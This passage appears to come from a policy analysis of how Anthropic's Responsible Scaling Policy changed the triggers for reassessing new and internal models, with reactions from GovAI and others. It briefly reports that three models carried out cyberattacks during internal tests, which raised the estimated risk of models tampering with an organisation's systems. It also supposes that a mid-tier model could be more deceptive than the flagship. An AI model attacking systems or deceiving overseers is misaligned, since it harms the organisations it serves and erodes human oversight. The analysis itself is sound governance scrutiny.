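The change of baseline matters most for new models that are not Anthropic's most capable. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-tier model, Anthropic wrote that the model "does not advance our capability frontier", which compares it with the most capable model Anthropic already had. Under version 2.0, that comparison would not have settled whether Sonnet 5 needed a full assessment, because staff had to compare a new model with the last one they had fully assessed.

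To illustrate the difference, suppose that in January Anthropic fully assesses a large model with 20 units of effective compute, and in March a small one with 4 units. It publishes an analysis of both. In May it has two new models ready.

| New model | Compared with the last one fully assessed (4 units) | Compared with the most capable one analysed (20 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-tier, 18 units | 4.5x: full assessment | 0.9x: no update |
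| Large, 45 units | 11x: full assessment | 2.25x: update if Anthropic considers this significant |

The old rule applies to both models here because Anthropic tested the small model last. If it had tested the large model last, the multiples would have been 0.9x and 2.25x, and the test clause would have applied to neither. Under the new rule, the order of testing doesn't matter. The new rule may be stricter for the large model, since Anthropic could treat an increase well under 4x as significant. It is looser for the mid-tier model. The old calendar clause could also have applied to that model if Anthropic had released it more than six months after the last full assessment.

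There is a sensible argument for leaving mid-tier models out of special updates. If Anthropic has shown that its most capable model is acceptably safe, a less capable model with the same safeguards should be at least as safe, and staff can focus on models that could have new capabilities.

The argument depends on three assumptions, any of which could fail. The first is that the weaker model has safeguards at least as good as the stronger model's. The second is that it behaves at least as well, which isn't guaranteed because a different training run can produce different habits. The rule for public releases is based only on capability, so a mid-tier model that was more deceptive than the flagship wouldn't trigger an update. The third is that the weaker model is weaker at everything relevant to catastrophic harm, but a model that is less capable overall can still be stronger in one area.

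The last problem could affect Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic calls less capable than Claude Opus 5.5 on *most* of its tests. The exceptions may be trivial, but readers would want to know if any involved biology or hacking. A rule that compared models separately in each dangerous subject would reveal such exceptions.

Anthropic can still report such differences in a system card, and the next Risk Report must cover every model deployed publicly by the coverage date, though the coverage can be brief. In version 3.0, Anthropic expected to analyse similar models together if it could justify the grouping. The misalignment chapter in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, runs to more than 60 pages and concentrates on two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal one called Model 2. The section on all the other models is about a page long.

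### The August 2026 report

The new rules also add public disclosure, as the case of Model 2 shows. The old trigger could require Anthropic to test an unreleased model, but not to tell the public that it existed. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), which summarizes another outlet's coverage, reports that Anthropic disclosed two successors to Mythos 5 in the August report. Model 2 was the more capable of the two, and staff were already using it heavily to write software and automate engineering work.

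Anthropic called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement", but a smaller leap than an earlier model, Mythos Preview. A noticeable improvement could be above or below 4x in effective compute, and could be significant or not under version 3.4, so it is hard to say which rule Model 2 would satisfy. Anthropic covered Model 2 in a regular report, so readers got an analysis of its risks either way. The report also describes a review process before internal deployment, a stage that the policy's timing rules don't cover.

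The same report points to a gap in any trigger that depends on capability, because new evidence about how existing models behave can make an assessment out of date without a new model being released. SC Media reports that Anthropic raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" for the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions, partly because three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

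Version 3.4 has no provision for an update between reports when staff raise the published risk estimate for a model. Its conditions concern a new public model or an internal one that is riskier than those already analysed, so the change can wait for the next regular report. Under version 2.0, the officer could have ordered a full assessment of an existing model for this reason or any other. Anthropic can still publish sooner, and a serious incident would put it under pressure to do so, but a rule requiring an update whenever staff raise a published estimate would be easy to add.

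### Anthropic's reasons and outside reactions

Anthropic said in its announcement of version 3.0 that one aim of the rewrite was to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Risk Reports serve that aim better than the old trigger did, because a preliminary assessment could end with no public record. But Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite was that one company can't keep the risk from AI low while its competitors press ahead. That argument concerns pauses and safeguards, and has little bearing on when to test. A company worried about falling behind could still run automated tests on a fixed schedule and compare the results with a stated number. Anthropic didn't separately explain why it gave up the fourfold figure.

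GovAI reports that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a capability threshold, because doing so could require very costly safeguards or even a pause. The reassessment trigger had a milder version of this problem, since calling a model "notably more capable" committed staff to about a month of work. Under version 3.0, calling a model "significantly more capable" commits Anthropic to publishing a discussion. That should make it easier for Anthropic to admit that a model is a big step forward, though the admission also achieves less.

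GovAI viewed version 3.0 negatively at first, then more favourably. It welcomed the coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses them, and said that no other frontier AI company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Its main reservation is that the reports rely on what Anthropic says about itself. GovAI says Anthropic is "grading its own homework" except when the policy guarantees an independent review, which it does only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold *and* leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important.

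This criticism also applies to the timing rules, because Anthropic alone decides whether a model is significantly more capable. GovAI reports the interval of three to six months without objecting to it. Its detailed list of changes in version 3.0 omits the end of both the fourfold trigger and the comprehensive assessment. The omission is understandable, since the loss of the commitment to pause was a much bigger change, but it means that one of the most careful outside reviews of the new policy doesn't examine what replaced the old trigger.

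GovAI also notes that the information in Risk Reports looks broadly similar to what California's SB-53 requires in quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. If so, the law now requires this kind of reporting every three months, the same interval that Anthropic found too demanding for its tests in 2024. Writing a quarterly report is easier than repeating a full round of tests, so the requirement doesn't show that Anthropic's complaint was wrong.

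Anthropic handles its legal obligations in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin has complained that this framework is weaker than the RSP and has no binding provisions on internal deployments, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If Calvin is right, the 30-day rule for internal models depends on a voluntary policy that Anthropic has revised four times since February. thezvi also reports that METR questioned the methodology of a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low.
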